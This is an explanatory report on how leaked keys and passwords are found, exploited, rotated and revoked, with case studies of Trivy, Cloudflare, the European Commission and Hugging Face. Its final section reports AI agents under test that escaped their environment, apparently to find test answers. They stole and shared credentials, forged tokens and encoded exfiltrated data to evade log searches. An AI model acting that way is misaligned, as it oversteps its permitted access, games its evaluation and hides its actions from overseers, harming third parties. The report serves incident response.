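If A keeps working on some servers for another quarter of an hour, as older Google keys did in Leon's test, a new B placed in the store during that time isn't safe. The company also shouldn't send the administrator's new token to a mailbox the old token can open. The search for new keys has to start from the time of the leak, which may be weeks before anyone noticed it. If the search finds D, the company has to check what D created, and keep going until it finds nothing more.

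### Trivy, 2026

Trivy is an open-source program that scans software for security flaws. Aqua Security, which develops it, keeps Trivy's code on GitHub and uses GitHub's automation service to build and publish new versions. The service runs scripts called *workflows*, which need credentials to publish anything.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in this automation and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, says the token was stolen on 27 February and belonged to aqua-bot, an account Aqua used for automated work. At least 33 workflows across Aqua's projects used the token. On 28 February, the attackers tested it by creating branches in Trivy's repository under aqua-bot's name.

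Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated credentials. Proulx at first wrote that Aqua had never replaced the aqua-bot token. Another researcher, Adnan Khan, then noticed in the public records that a scheduled workflow using the token had failed six times in a row from 28 February and begun working again on the evening of 1 March, and Proulx corrected the claim. It looks like the old token stopped working before the workflow had the new one, so Aqua probably did replace the token and accepted some disruption to do it.

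The attackers returned anyway, and at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March they began publishing a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags for trivy-action, the build step that runs Trivy inside other people's workflows. A *tag* is a label such as "0.34.2" that points to a particular version of the code, and many projects fetch whatever the tag points to. Those projects now ran code that copied credentials from the build machine before running the usual scan, so the output looked normal. According to Proulx, over 10,000 workflows refer to trivy-action.

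Aqua says it had identified and contained the attack by about 20:38. But ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) records the attackers using aqua-bot to add credential-stealing workflows to three Aqua repositories between 21:31 and 21:37, and Aqua itself lists trivy-action as unsafe until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua took this as confirmation that the attackers had regained access after its first attempt at containment.

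Aqua Security describes the 1 March rotation as "not fully comprehensive" and says that the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid. The project's own advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* and OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) reproduce, says the rotation was not "atomic", meaning that Aqua didn't revoke all the credentials at once. The rotation took a few days. According to the advisory, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets during that time, which could have let them keep their access until 19 March.

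That would be the mistake in the example with A, B and C, but the advisory presents it only as a possibility. Aqua's wording would also fit a simpler failure, in which somebody left a credential off the list and the attackers never needed to read a new one. The first failure calls for a better replacement order and the second for a more complete list, and neither remedy would have prevented the other failure. On 20 March Proulx said it was an open question how the attackers had got back in, and ramimac.me listed it as unresolved. Aqua's later timeline mentions "still-valid credentials" without naming them.

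Proulx did find one secret that Aqua had missed, a key from 2019 that the project uses to sign some of its Linux packages. Aqua hadn't replaced it by 20 March. A signing key doesn't let anyone change code on GitHub, so it can't explain the attackers' return by itself. But anyone who stole it could sign a malicious package in Aqua's name.

Aqua then locked down all the automated actions, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organisation. Its closing announcement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, posted by the maintainer itaysk, says that no previously issued credential is still valid. By then the problem had spread to Trivy's users, who had to replace every secret their affected workflows could reach. Attackers used stolen publishing tokens to spread a worm through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and the European Commission was among those breached.

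### Cloudflare, 2023

Cloudflare had a better-documented failure of the simpler kind. In October 2023 an intruder broke into the support system of Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies, and used a token from there to enter Cloudflare's systems. That month Cloudflare wrote that its response team had acted quickly to identify the full scope of the compromise. CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach* quotes Okta saying it had told customers on 19 October how to rotate their credentials.

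Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare rotated thousands of credentials but missed one service token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused. This was a poor reason to leave them out. Unused credentials should be the easiest to revoke, because revoking them breaks nothing.

On 15 November the intruder used two of the four to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. One of them, an account for the planning tool Smartsheet, had administrator rights over the bug tracker. This account corresponds to C in the example. The next day he used it to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so that he would still have access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November he installed a remote-control program on the server.

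Cloudflare's security team got an automatic alert at 16:00 on 23 November, after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. The team deactivated that account at 16:35, then found and deactivated the fake employee's account at 17:23. This was the right order, but the remote-control program didn't depend on either account. The last sign of the intruder came at 10:44 the next morning, about eighteen hours after the team deactivated the Smartsheet account, and Cloudflare removed the program at 11:59. A search for what an intruder has created therefore has to cover installed software as well as keys and accounts.

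The intruder had also read tickets about rotating secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. According to Proulx, the Trivy attackers used aqua-bot to delete the public discussion of the February incident. If a company plans its rotation in a system that the stolen credentials can open, the intruder may be able to see which credentials it has overlooked.

Cloudflare found no evidence that the intruder had reached customer data or the company's global network, but it still rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 in total. The rotation lasted until 5 January and took much more work than checking four supposedly unused credentials in October would have.

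### When the user has to choose the replacement

A company can replace its own keys, but it needs its customers to replace their passwords, and many don't. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?*, measured this using data from 249 people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers in 2017 and 2018. A browser extension recorded a scrambled form of each password they typed and an estimate of its strength, so the researchers could detect changes without seeing the passwords.

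Sixty-three participants had accounts at one of nine sites that announced a breach during the study. Only 21 of them changed their password there, 8 of them within three months. For 12 of the 21, the new password or passwords were no stronger than the old ones.

People did less to protect their accounts on other sites. The 21 who changed a password had an average of 30 similar passwords elsewhere. Fourteen of them changed at least one of these within the next month, averaging about four each. An intruder who tried the leaked password or a similar one on other sites could still have gotten into many accounts.

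The sample was small and included many students, and most of the affected participants were Yahoo users. The researchers also didn't know who had received a notice of the breach, so some participants may never have heard about it. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens after a public announcement than of how people respond to a clear personal warning.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) measured how often a stranger could work out a new password from the old one, using more than 7,700 closed accounts at a university that had made people change their passwords regularly. The researchers wrote a program that tried small edits to an old password, such as capitalising a letter, raising a digit by one or moving the number from the end to the front.

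One of their lists had 534 such edits. That gives 534 + 534² = 285,690 sequences of one or two edits, and about 153 million if three are allowed, so the order of the guesses matters a lot. The researchers proved that finding the best order is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is both fast and always right. But a simple approach comes reasonably close. The program takes accounts for which both passwords are already known, picks the sequence of edits that turns one password into the other for the most accounts, sets those accounts aside and repeats. The average number of sequences it tries is at most 4*d* times the best possible, where *d* is the largest number of edits allowed.

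With this method, an attacker who knew the old password and could test guesses on their own computer, for example against a stolen password file, could find the new one for 41% of accounts in under three seconds each. The success rate rose to 63% for accounts whose owners had made such edits before. For 17% of accounts, the attacker needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on an ordinary login page.

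These people changed their passwords because a deadline had arrived. Someone who knows that a stranger has the old password might take more care, and Bhagavatula and colleagues found some sign of this. Passwords that people chose after a breach were less similar to the ones they replaced than other new passwords were, although 7 of the 21 people still reused at least three consecutive characters.

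Zhang and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on regular password expiry. The US agency NIST now forbids it in SP 800-63B-4, its current standard for logins, but requires sites to force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. In *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, NIST also tells sites to compare each new password with a list of common, expected and compromised ones. Sites compare the whole password, not parts of it, so if the customer changes her password from her dog's name and 2025 to her dog's name and 2026, the site will accept it unless that exact password is on the list. NIST also requires sites to allow password managers, which can generate a random replacement.

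A forced password change can also go wrong if the site asks only for the old password before it accepts a new one. A stranger who has the leaked password can log in first, choose the replacement, and lock the customer out. The site should stop accepting the old password at once and confirm the customer's identity in some other way.

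## How fast leaked credentials are used and how fast they are cancelled

How soon a stranger will try a leaked key partly determines whether a company should accept an outage to revoke it at once. Researchers have measured that delay by leaking working keys on purpose and recording every use. On GitHub, the first use usually comes within minutes. Owners often take months or years to revoke keys that leaked by accident.

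### Keys leaked on purpose

Most of these researchers leak AWS keys, which criminals can turn into money by running machines at the owner's expense. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac.me, 2024) lists such tests going back to 2020. Some researchers plant a real key to an account that holds nothing of value, while others plant a *canary token*, a decoy key that grants no access but alerts its owner when someone tries it.

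Clutch Security left AWS keys on code-hosting sites, package registries and forums. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), intruders used the keys to log in to Clutch's test accounts, explore them, gain further permissions and try to run expensive computing jobs. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a similar test by Idan Ben Ari of Cybenari, who used canary tokens. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* also uses canary tokens and covers three code-hosting sites.

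| Where the key leaked | Clutch: time to use | Cybenari: time to use | Truffle Security: number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A few minutes | About 2 minutes | 43 in the first hour |
| Docker Hub | A few minutes | About 7 days | Not tested |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Several hours | About 2 minutes | Not tested |
| Pastebin (text snippets) | Several hours | About 1 hour | Not tested |
| GitLab | 1 to 5 days | Never | 2 in the first hour |
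| npm (JavaScript packages) | Never | Under a minute | Not tested |
| Bitbucket | Not tested | Never | None in 48 hours |

The tests produced similar results for GitHub but for little else. Clutch's and Cybenari's results for npm and Docker Hub are nearly opposite. A single scanner that starts or stops watching a site could change the result, so a "never" in this table is not a good reason to leave a leaked key active.

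Truffle Security attributes its results to how easily a program can find new code. GitHub publishes a live feed of new commits (saved changes to a project). GitLab lets a program sort projects by recent activity, which takes more work, and Bitbucket offers neither. An earlier GitHub scanner, described in *How bad can it git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), found a leaked secret after a median of 20 seconds, using one ordinary API key and GitHub's default request limits.

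Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test of a different accident, in which someone makes a private repository public and later hides it again. Codatus put a live AWS key in each of 75 throwaway repositories and made 15 of them public for each of five periods, ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours. No outsider used the keys from the repositories that were public for 60 seconds. The earliest use came 6 minutes after a repository became public, and most first uses came at around 8 minutes.

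Outsiders used the keys 139 times, and 38 of those uses came after the repository was private again. They came from three sources:

- One operation, on two rented servers, accounted for 126 uses. It took keys from 32 repositories and kept testing them for a day.
- A machine running TruffleHog, an open-source secret scanner, tested 8 keys once each.
- One machine made the other 5 requests, with keys from 2 repositories. It listed the virtual machines and database tables in the accounts behind them.

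The first two sources only checked whether the keys were live. They sent a GetCallerIdentity request, which identifies the account and user behind a key and changes nothing. These checks made up 134 of the 139 uses, and the other 5 did more than check.

Some of those checks may have come from people who meant to warn the owner. When Pack planted his decoy keys on GitHub for the SANS Internet Storm Center, almost all the attempts to use them came from one company. But a thief also has to test which keys work, and his check looks the same in the log. Repeated checks over a day suggest somebody is keeping a stock of working keys, perhaps to use or sell later.

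The log also does not record people who read a key without trying it, so several strangers may have copies of a key that nobody has used. GitGuardian emailed Codatus about 9 of the repositories, and a service called leakscanner emailed about one, but Codatus could not tie any of the 139 uses to either of them.

Attackers may also avoid bait. *CloudKeys in the Air*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group that appeared to ignore AWS accounts that had leaked keys repeatedly, so the researchers had to create a new account for each leak. Truffle Security says that some scanners recognise canary tokens and skip them. Tests with planted keys therefore measure automated scanners quite well but may miss more careful attackers.

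### How long leaked credentials stay valid

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of valid secrets from 2022 still worked four years later. The company scans public GitHub commits for secrets and, where it can, checks with the provider whether each one works. Nearly 70% of the same secrets still worked in January 2025, so only about one in twelve of that 70% stopped working in the following year.

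Secrets from later years show a similar pattern. According to GitGuardian, 66% of valid secrets from 2023 still worked, as did 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Each figure covers a different group of secrets, so they don't show how one group changed over time, but they suggest that owners who revoke a key mostly do so in the first year, and that a key that survives that long will probably survive much longer.

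These figures come from a vendor, GitGuardian, and cover only secrets that appeared in public code, were of a type GitGuardian can test, and still worked when it tested them. They leave out the most careful owners, who noticed the leak and revoked the key before that test. They also leave out most passwords and private keys, which GitGuardian can't test automatically. GitGuardian doesn't say how many secrets it retested or which services they belonged to. It estimates that about 10% of valid secrets can do little harm, for example because they open only a test environment.

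In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services, including cloud and payment providers. They searched the pages as a browser had loaded them in September 2025, tested each candidate key with a harmless request, and found 1,748 that worked. They also looked for these keys in older copies of the pages, going back up to five years. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months, and some for the full five years.

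That average doesn't describe all leaks either, because a search on a single day finds long exposures more often than short ones. A key that stays on a page for a year is 365 times as likely to be there on a given day as a key that stays for one day. But the exposures the researchers found had not ended yet, so they must have lasted longer than the time measured.

On 10 August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that it had found in public places since August 2022, and 88% still worked (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 2026). All of them had worked when it first found them. It could read the creation date of 2,903 live keys, and half of those were more than five years old.

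Most of these keys probably give access to very little. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle Security could see, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents, which suggests that the typical account was an abandoned experiment. Someone who has forgotten an account has no reason to replace its key. But 50 accounts spent over $1,000 that month, and 768 of the live keys gave full control of company AWS accounts.

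### What owners do after a warning

Demir and colleagues also notified the owners. They sent 9,746 emails, 58% of which bounced, and reached 1,727 websites. They checked whether each key was still on the page and still worked every day for two weeks, and once more after about six months.

| Time since the first email | Keys still on the page | Keys that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,405 | 1,175 |
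| 14 days | 706 | 865 |
| 172 days | 1,019 | 660 |

(The starting totals differ, probably because some providers blocked the researchers' test requests.)

Within two weeks, owners removed half of the keys from their pages but revoked only about a quarter. After nearly six months, 56% of the keys that had worked at the start still worked. The number of keys on the pages had also risen again by then, and Demir and colleagues think developers put them back by accident. The study had no comparison group of owners who weren't emailed, but past copies of the pages suggest that only about 10% of keys normally disappear in their first month, so the emails probably made a difference.

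The response varied a lot between services. Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys within the two weeks, but only one Telegram key and one key for Bitly, a link-shortening service. The researchers suggest that owners who remove a key without revoking it may think removal is enough, may no longer use the key, or may use it in so many places that replacing it would take a lot of work. A few owners replied that their keys were safe to publish, but several of them discovered that the keys allowed more than they had intended only after further questions.

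Truffle Security had less success on GitLab and Bitbucket. It found over 22,000 live secrets there in autumn 2025 and notified the users and services concerned. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. Truffle Security says 63.7% of the developers had done nothing. The most common failed repair was to replace the secret in the current file but leave it in the project's history.

Even a security agency can be slow to cancel leaked credentials. In May, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on a public GitHub repository called "Private CISA", which a contractor's employee maintained for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The account went offline shortly after outsiders warned CISA, but the AWS keys in the repository worked for another 48 hours.

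Warning the issuer of a leaked credential sometimes works better than warning its owner. GitGuardian and Google looked for TLS certificates whose private keys had leaked and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations. Fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, which revoked every affected certificate.

### Automatic revocation and quarantine

In GitHub's secret-scanning partner programme, a service registers the format of its keys, and GitHub automatically searches every public commit for matching strings and reports them to the service. The service then decides what to do. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, for example, disable the key or notify its owner, according to Demir and colleagues. Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket. It attributes the difference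 to the programme, although the three sites' users may also differ.

AWS leaves the key working but *quarantines* the user it belongs to by attaching a policy that denies a list of actions. It also opens a support case with instructions for the owner. The stated aim is to limit unauthorised charges "while not impacting the existing resources". This is a compromise, since cancelling the key at once could cause an outage.

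When Unit 42 planted keys on GitHub in 2023, AWS applied its quarantine policy within two minutes. In one recorded case, an attacker began exploring the account about four minutes later but could not do much. The researchers then removed the quarantine to see what the attacker would have done without it. The attacker's software made more than 400 requests in seven minutes and started large virtual machines in several regions to mine cryptocurrency.

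In Codatus's 2026 test, the quarantine took much longer to arrive, between 4.5 and 9 hours. Unit 42 had added its keys to a public repository, while Codatus had made private repositories public. GitHub or AWS may handle these two events differently, but neither test can show whether they do. An owner shouldn't count on a quarantine arriving as quickly as it did for Unit 42.

A quarantined key also remains useful to a thief. The current policy, which AWS (2024) last edited in March 2026, forbids starting virtual machines, creating users and keys, reading or deleting files in Amazon's S3 storage, and running AI models through its Bedrock service. It consists only of prohibitions, so it doesn't affect any action that it fails to name. If the user's own permissions allow it, a thief can still:

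- read tables in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases;
- fetch passwords and keys from Secrets Manager, Amazon's secret store;
- assume another role and use that role's permissions, which the quarantine doesn't restrict.

So if the medical-supplies company kept its customer records in DynamoDB, the quarantine would not protect them. AWS occasionally extends the list. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, counted about 29 additions that October. The policy also stops the quarantined user from deactivating or deleting keys. This prevents a thief from locking the owner out, but it also means an engineer needs a different login to cancel the leaked key.

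About one in six of the leaked AWS keys that Truffle Security found belonged to an account's root user, and root keys are the most powerful kind. The quarantine presumably can't restrict them, because AWS attaches it to ordinary users, groups and roles, and according to Truffle Security nobody can narrow a root key's permissions.

Quarantine gives the owner time to revoke the key, but many owners don't revoke it. Of the 7,590 live keys in Truffle Security's retest that belonged to ordinary users, 929 belonged to users in quarantine. For 112 of these, AWS had applied a version of the quarantine policy that it retired in 2023, so the owners had ignored the warning for about three years or more.

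An owner who would rather risk an outage than leave a leaked credential active can automate revocation. Clutch published a free tool that disables any key AWS has flagged. Truffle Security built a GitHub workflow that scans each new commit and revokes any GitHub access token it finds. In a demonstration, a token stopped working 12 seconds after a developer uploaded it.

### The chance that a leaked key is still unused

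A simple model shows how much these delays matter. Suppose that half of all keys leaked in a certain place are used within a time *m*, and that the chance of a first use is the same in every minute until it happens. Then half of the keys are still unused after *m*, a quarter after 2*m* and an eighth after 3*m*. In general, the probability that a key is still unused after time *T* is

2^(−*T*/*m*).

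The following figures are an illustration for *m* = 5 minutes, which is roughly what the tests on GitHub suggest.

| Time until the key stops working | Chance that nobody has used it |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 97% |
| 1 minute | 87% |
| 16 minutes | 11% |
| 1 hour | 0.02% |

Leon measured a median revocation delay of about 16 minutes for older Google keys. In this model, even if the owner deleted such a key the moment it leaked, a stranger would have an 89% chance of using it before the deletion took effect.

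The chance per minute isn't constant. In Codatus's test, nobody used a key for the first six minutes, and then most of the first uses came close together. So a real owner may have a few safe minutes that the model doesn't show, followed by a sharper drop. The model also counts a check as a use, although most first uses on GitHub seem to do no damage by themselves. Finally, *m* depends on where the key leaks. The medical-supplies company leaked its key in a public support ticket, where someone might find it within a minute or only after days.

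### When scheduled rotation helps

If nobody notices the leak, the key works until it expires or until the next scheduled rotation.

Suppose a company replaces a key every *L* days, and the key is equally likely to leak at any time in that period. A leaked key then stays valid for another *L*/2 days on average, or 45 days with 90-day rotation. The average will be higher if keys tend to leak when they are new, for example because a developer pastes a fresh key into a file to try it out.

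Whether 45 days is short enough depends on how quickly strangers find the key. Averaging the model over all possible moments of the leak gives the probability that the key expires before anyone uses it:

(*m* / (*L* ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*m*)).

| Lifetime of the key | Expires unused if *m* = 5 minutes | Expires unused if *m* = 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 12% | 99.5% |
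| 1 day | 0.5% | 89% |
| 90 days | 0.006% | 5% |

Rotating keys every 90 days hardly ever prevents the first use of a leaked key. To prevent that, a key has to expire in about the time a thief needs to start using it, which is one reason to give agents credentials that last only minutes. But 90-day rotation still limits how long a thief can keep using a key, and most of the exposures that Demir and colleagues found would have ended many months earlier with it.

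That holds only if the new key doesn't leak in the same way. Clutch replaced some of its planted keys every hour and leaked each replacement too. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, attackers compromised the replacements at the same rate as before. Clutch concludes that traditional rotation "solves nothing", which goes too far. Because Clutch leaked every new key itself, the test could hardly have shown more than that rotation doesn't help while the leak stays open.

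Website owners who replied to Demir and colleagues often blamed build tools for copying private settings into the code that every visitor's browser downloads. If an owner rotates a leaked key without fixing the tool, the next build will publish the new key.

### FlipIt

Rotation also takes work, so a company has to decide how often to do it without knowing whether anyone has stolen the current key. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as a key. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. For the defender a move might be a rotation, and for the attacker a theft. Neither can see who has control until they move. Each player's *benefit* is the fraction of time they control the resource minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

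In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and each starts at a random moment. Say the company rotates every *L* days and the attacker steals the key every *A* days, where *A* is at least *L*. Each theft comes at a random moment between two rotations, so it gives him control for *L*/2 days on average. He therefore has control for a fraction *L*/(2*A*) of the time. If a theft costs him as much as *c* days of control are worth to him, it follows from the definition that his benefit is

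*L*/(2*A*) − *c*/*A* = (*L*/2 − *c*)/*A*.

This is negative whenever *L* is less than 2*c*, no matter how rarely he steals, and stealing more often than the company rotates doesn't help him either. If a theft costs the attacker the equivalent of 10 days of control, the company can make stealing pointless by rotating slightly more often than every 20 days.

Whether this is worthwhile for the company depends on how much each rotation costs. If a rotation costs as much as one day of control over the key is worth, rotating every 20 days uses up 5% of the key's value. If it costs as much as 15 days of control, the same schedule uses up 75%. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make their own moves much cheaper than the attacker's, for example by automating them.

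The company in this example fixes its schedule first and the attacker responds. If both instead adjust their schedules until neither can do better by changing only its own, the side with higher costs gains nothing. When the costs are equal, each controls the key half the time and neither gains anything.

Regular rotation works badly against an attacker who can find out when the last rotation happened. If he knows that the company replaces its key on the first of every month, he can steal the new one on the second and use it for almost the whole month. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the company can avoid this by choosing its intervals at random from an exponential distribution. The attacker then can't use the time since the last rotation to predict the next one, and his best response is to steal at regular intervals, regardless of what he has learned about past rotations. In their experiments,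 the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time after each rotation before starting the random interval.

FlipIt fits an attacker who has to break into a server again each time he wants a new key. It offers little help against the scanners on GitHub, because an attacker who already has a scanner running spends almost nothing to collect one more key. With *c* that small, the company would have to rotate every few minutes or even seconds to deter him. The game also assumes that rotation returns control to the defender, which isn't true if the attacker has used the old key to create another.

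## Finding what a credential opened before it was cancelled

Revoking the payment key at 11:00 stops the stranger from using it again, but the company still doesn't know what he did with it in the previous two hours. It has to find out before it can decide which customers to warn and which other credentials to revoke. Most of the evidence is in logs, and services delete old logs on a schedule, so someone should save copies as soon as the key is revoked.

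### Following a credential through the logs

The investigation starts at the verifier, in this case the payment provider, because the stranger had to send the key there every time he used it. The provider's log probably lists the time, network address and operation of each request. An engineer sets aside the requests from the company's own programs. Among the rest, she finds that someone at an unfamiliar address downloaded last month's payment records at 9:40.

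Sorting requests by address can miss some of the stranger's, because any he sends through one of the company's own servers look legitimate. If a dozen programs share the key, the engineer may not be able to tell which of them made a request.

What she finds in the first log determines where she looks next.

| What the stranger did with the credential | What to check next |
|---|---|
| Read a secret store or settings file | The logs of every system that accepts the secrets in it |
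| Created a key, user or access token | Everything anyone did with the new credential |
| Opened a database or storage bucket | Its record of reads, or how much data left it |
| Changed code, settings or records | The differences from a copy made before the leak |

If the engineer searches only for the leaked key's identifier, she will find the request that created a second key but nothing the stranger did with it.

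The use of a stolen signing key is harder to trace, because the thief can make access tokens that the issuer has no record of. The engineer has to compare the tokens that servers accepted with the issuer's records. An accepted token with no matching record is probably a forgery.

The logs that would show what a credential opened often don't exist. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, offers 90 days of history by default and covers administrative actions, such as creating a key. It doesn't record who read which file in storage unless the customer turned that on beforehand. Demir and colleagues measured an average exposure about four times as long as the 90-day history.

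### "No evidence of access" and "evidence of no access"

After an investigation, companies often announce that they found "no evidence" of access to customer data. That finding is evidence that no access occurred only if they have a record that would have shown such access.

The difference can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone checks the logs, that a stranger used the key. Let *d* be the probability that the logs would show it if he had. If the logs show nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that he used the key anyway:

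*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The simple model in the previous section gave *p* = 89% for a key that worked for 16 minutes after it leaked on GitHub. The table compares that key with one that leaked somewhere obscure, where *p* might be 10%.

| Chance that the logs would show a use (*d*) | Chance of an unseen use, GitHub leak | Chance of an unseen use, obscure leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no logs) | 89% | 10% |
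| 50% | 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 45% | 1% |
| 99% | 7% | 0.1% |

With no logs, finding nothing tells the company nothing. Even fairly good logs leave the GitHub key close to an even bet.

The value of *d* also depends on what the company wants to rule out. Suppose it never logged reads of its 300 GB customer database but knows from network records that only 2 GB left the database server that week. The stranger can't have copied the whole database, even compressed, but he could easily have copied one customer's diagnosis, which takes up a few hundred bytes.

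Where logs are missing, the safest assumption is that the stranger did everything the credential allowed for as long as it worked. The company should base this on the permissions the credential had at the time, since someone may have reduced them during the response, and then narrow the assumption wherever another record justifies it. Assuming the worst may mean warning many customers whose data nobody touched, so it makes more sense for a key to medical records than for a key to a test server.

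### The European Commission, March 2026

Attackers stole secrets through the compromised Trivy scanner, including an AWS key belonging to the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, published an account of what followed.

| Date in March | Credentials | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Attackers steal the key, use it to search for more secrets, and create another key for an existing user | They begin exploring the cloud account |
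| 24 | The keys still work | The Commission's security staff get alerts about suspicious requests and unusually heavy network traffic |
| 25 | The Commission disables the stolen key and the newly created ones | The attackers keep what they have copied |
| 28 | The keys remain disabled | An extortion group, ShinyHunters, publishes about 340 GB (91.7 GB compressed) |

The Commission disabled the keys within about a day of the first alerts, and CERT-EU reports no use of them afterwards. The revocation seems to have worked, but it came six days after the theft and did not affect the copied data. Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reports that a spokesman said on 27 March that the Commission had detected and blocked the attack and was still investigating its extent. ITPro's *European Commission confirms data breach as ShinyHunters group claims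 responsibility* quotes a Commission statement that its swift response had "ensured the incident was contained". That fairly described the cloud account, but not the data, which ShinyHunters published the day after the spokesman's comments.

The spokesman dated the breach to 24 March, the day of the alerts. An engineer who searched the logs only from that date onward would have missed the theft and the second key. CERT-EU thinks the attackers created that key to evade detection. It advises other organisations to check CloudTrail for new keys on existing users and for unusual calls to the AWS service that identifies who holds a key.

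Investigators learned much about the theft from the published files. The files relate to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web-hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. They include names, email addresses and at least 51,992 files from outgoing email. Most of the email files are automatic notifications with little content, but some are bounced replies that may contain what a member of the public wrote. CERT-EU was still analysing the databases when it published its account.

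The stolen key also had management rights that could have let the attackers into other Commission accounts. CERT-EU says it has so far found "no indication" that this happened, but it doesn't describe the logging in those accounts, so outsiders can't judge how reassuring that is. It is also unclear how many groups had the key. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) says it isn't known whether the original attackers passed their access to ShinyHunters or whether ShinyHunters handled only the extortion.

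### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

The agents started with credentials that Hugging Face's users had leaked. One agent found 14 of them in a public dataset and shared them with other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report. Once inside, the agents took Hugging Face's own credentials for its cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging system. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one stored secret that contained 136 keys.

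The agents also obtained a signing key. One of them used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Rotating the user's own access token presumably wouldn't have prevented this, because the forged token didn't depend on it.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had revoked and rotated the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to rotate their access tokens and review recent account activity, and said the company would contact any affected customers or partners directly.

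Hugging Face had to work out which credentials the agents had taken before it could revoke them. The agents had split, scrambled and compressed the data they sent out, so stolen credentials didn't appear in the logs as readable text. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports the company's later finding that a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets. Investigators found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding. A company that stopped at the plain search would have missed them, which is a good reason to replace more credentials than the logs clearly show were stolen.

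Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs. It then ran an open model on its own servers. This also kept the logs in-house, which mattered because they contained working credentials, and sending them to an outside analyst could have caused another leak.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in someone else's account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's later report says only that Hugging Face had already rotated two of them. The match helped both companies realise that they were investigating the same intrusion. This is a reason to keep a record of revoked credentials, or at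 least of their identifiers.

Rotating the credentials couldn't undo the exposure of data the agents had already read. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that they also read metadata about search queries. Dubach points out that the loss went beyond the five datasets. The agents also read an internal database, and OpenAI says they downloaded four private code repositories.

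Hugging Face's first notice contained both kinds of finding. It reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, but described its published software as "verified clean". According to noze, the published packages matched their expected *digests*, short values calculated from a file's contents that change if the file does. A matching digest is evidence that a file hasn't been altered, provided that the intruder couldn't also change the expected value. This evidence covers only the published packages. OpenAI reports that its agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but that the change never reached a release.

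The evidence about copying is weaker. noze says network records rule out bulk extraction from the internal database, but Dubach notes that this finding covers only the logs and machines Hugging Face examined. Small thefts would also be hard to see in such records. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent read just ten protected rows of a dataset.

The agents stored some of the stolen material in public Hugging Face repositories, where it was briefly available to anyone. HiddenLayer, a security company monitoring the site, found two of these repositories and copied files from them, but nobody can say who else did. HiddenLayer listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510, including stolen files that were largely intact, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026).

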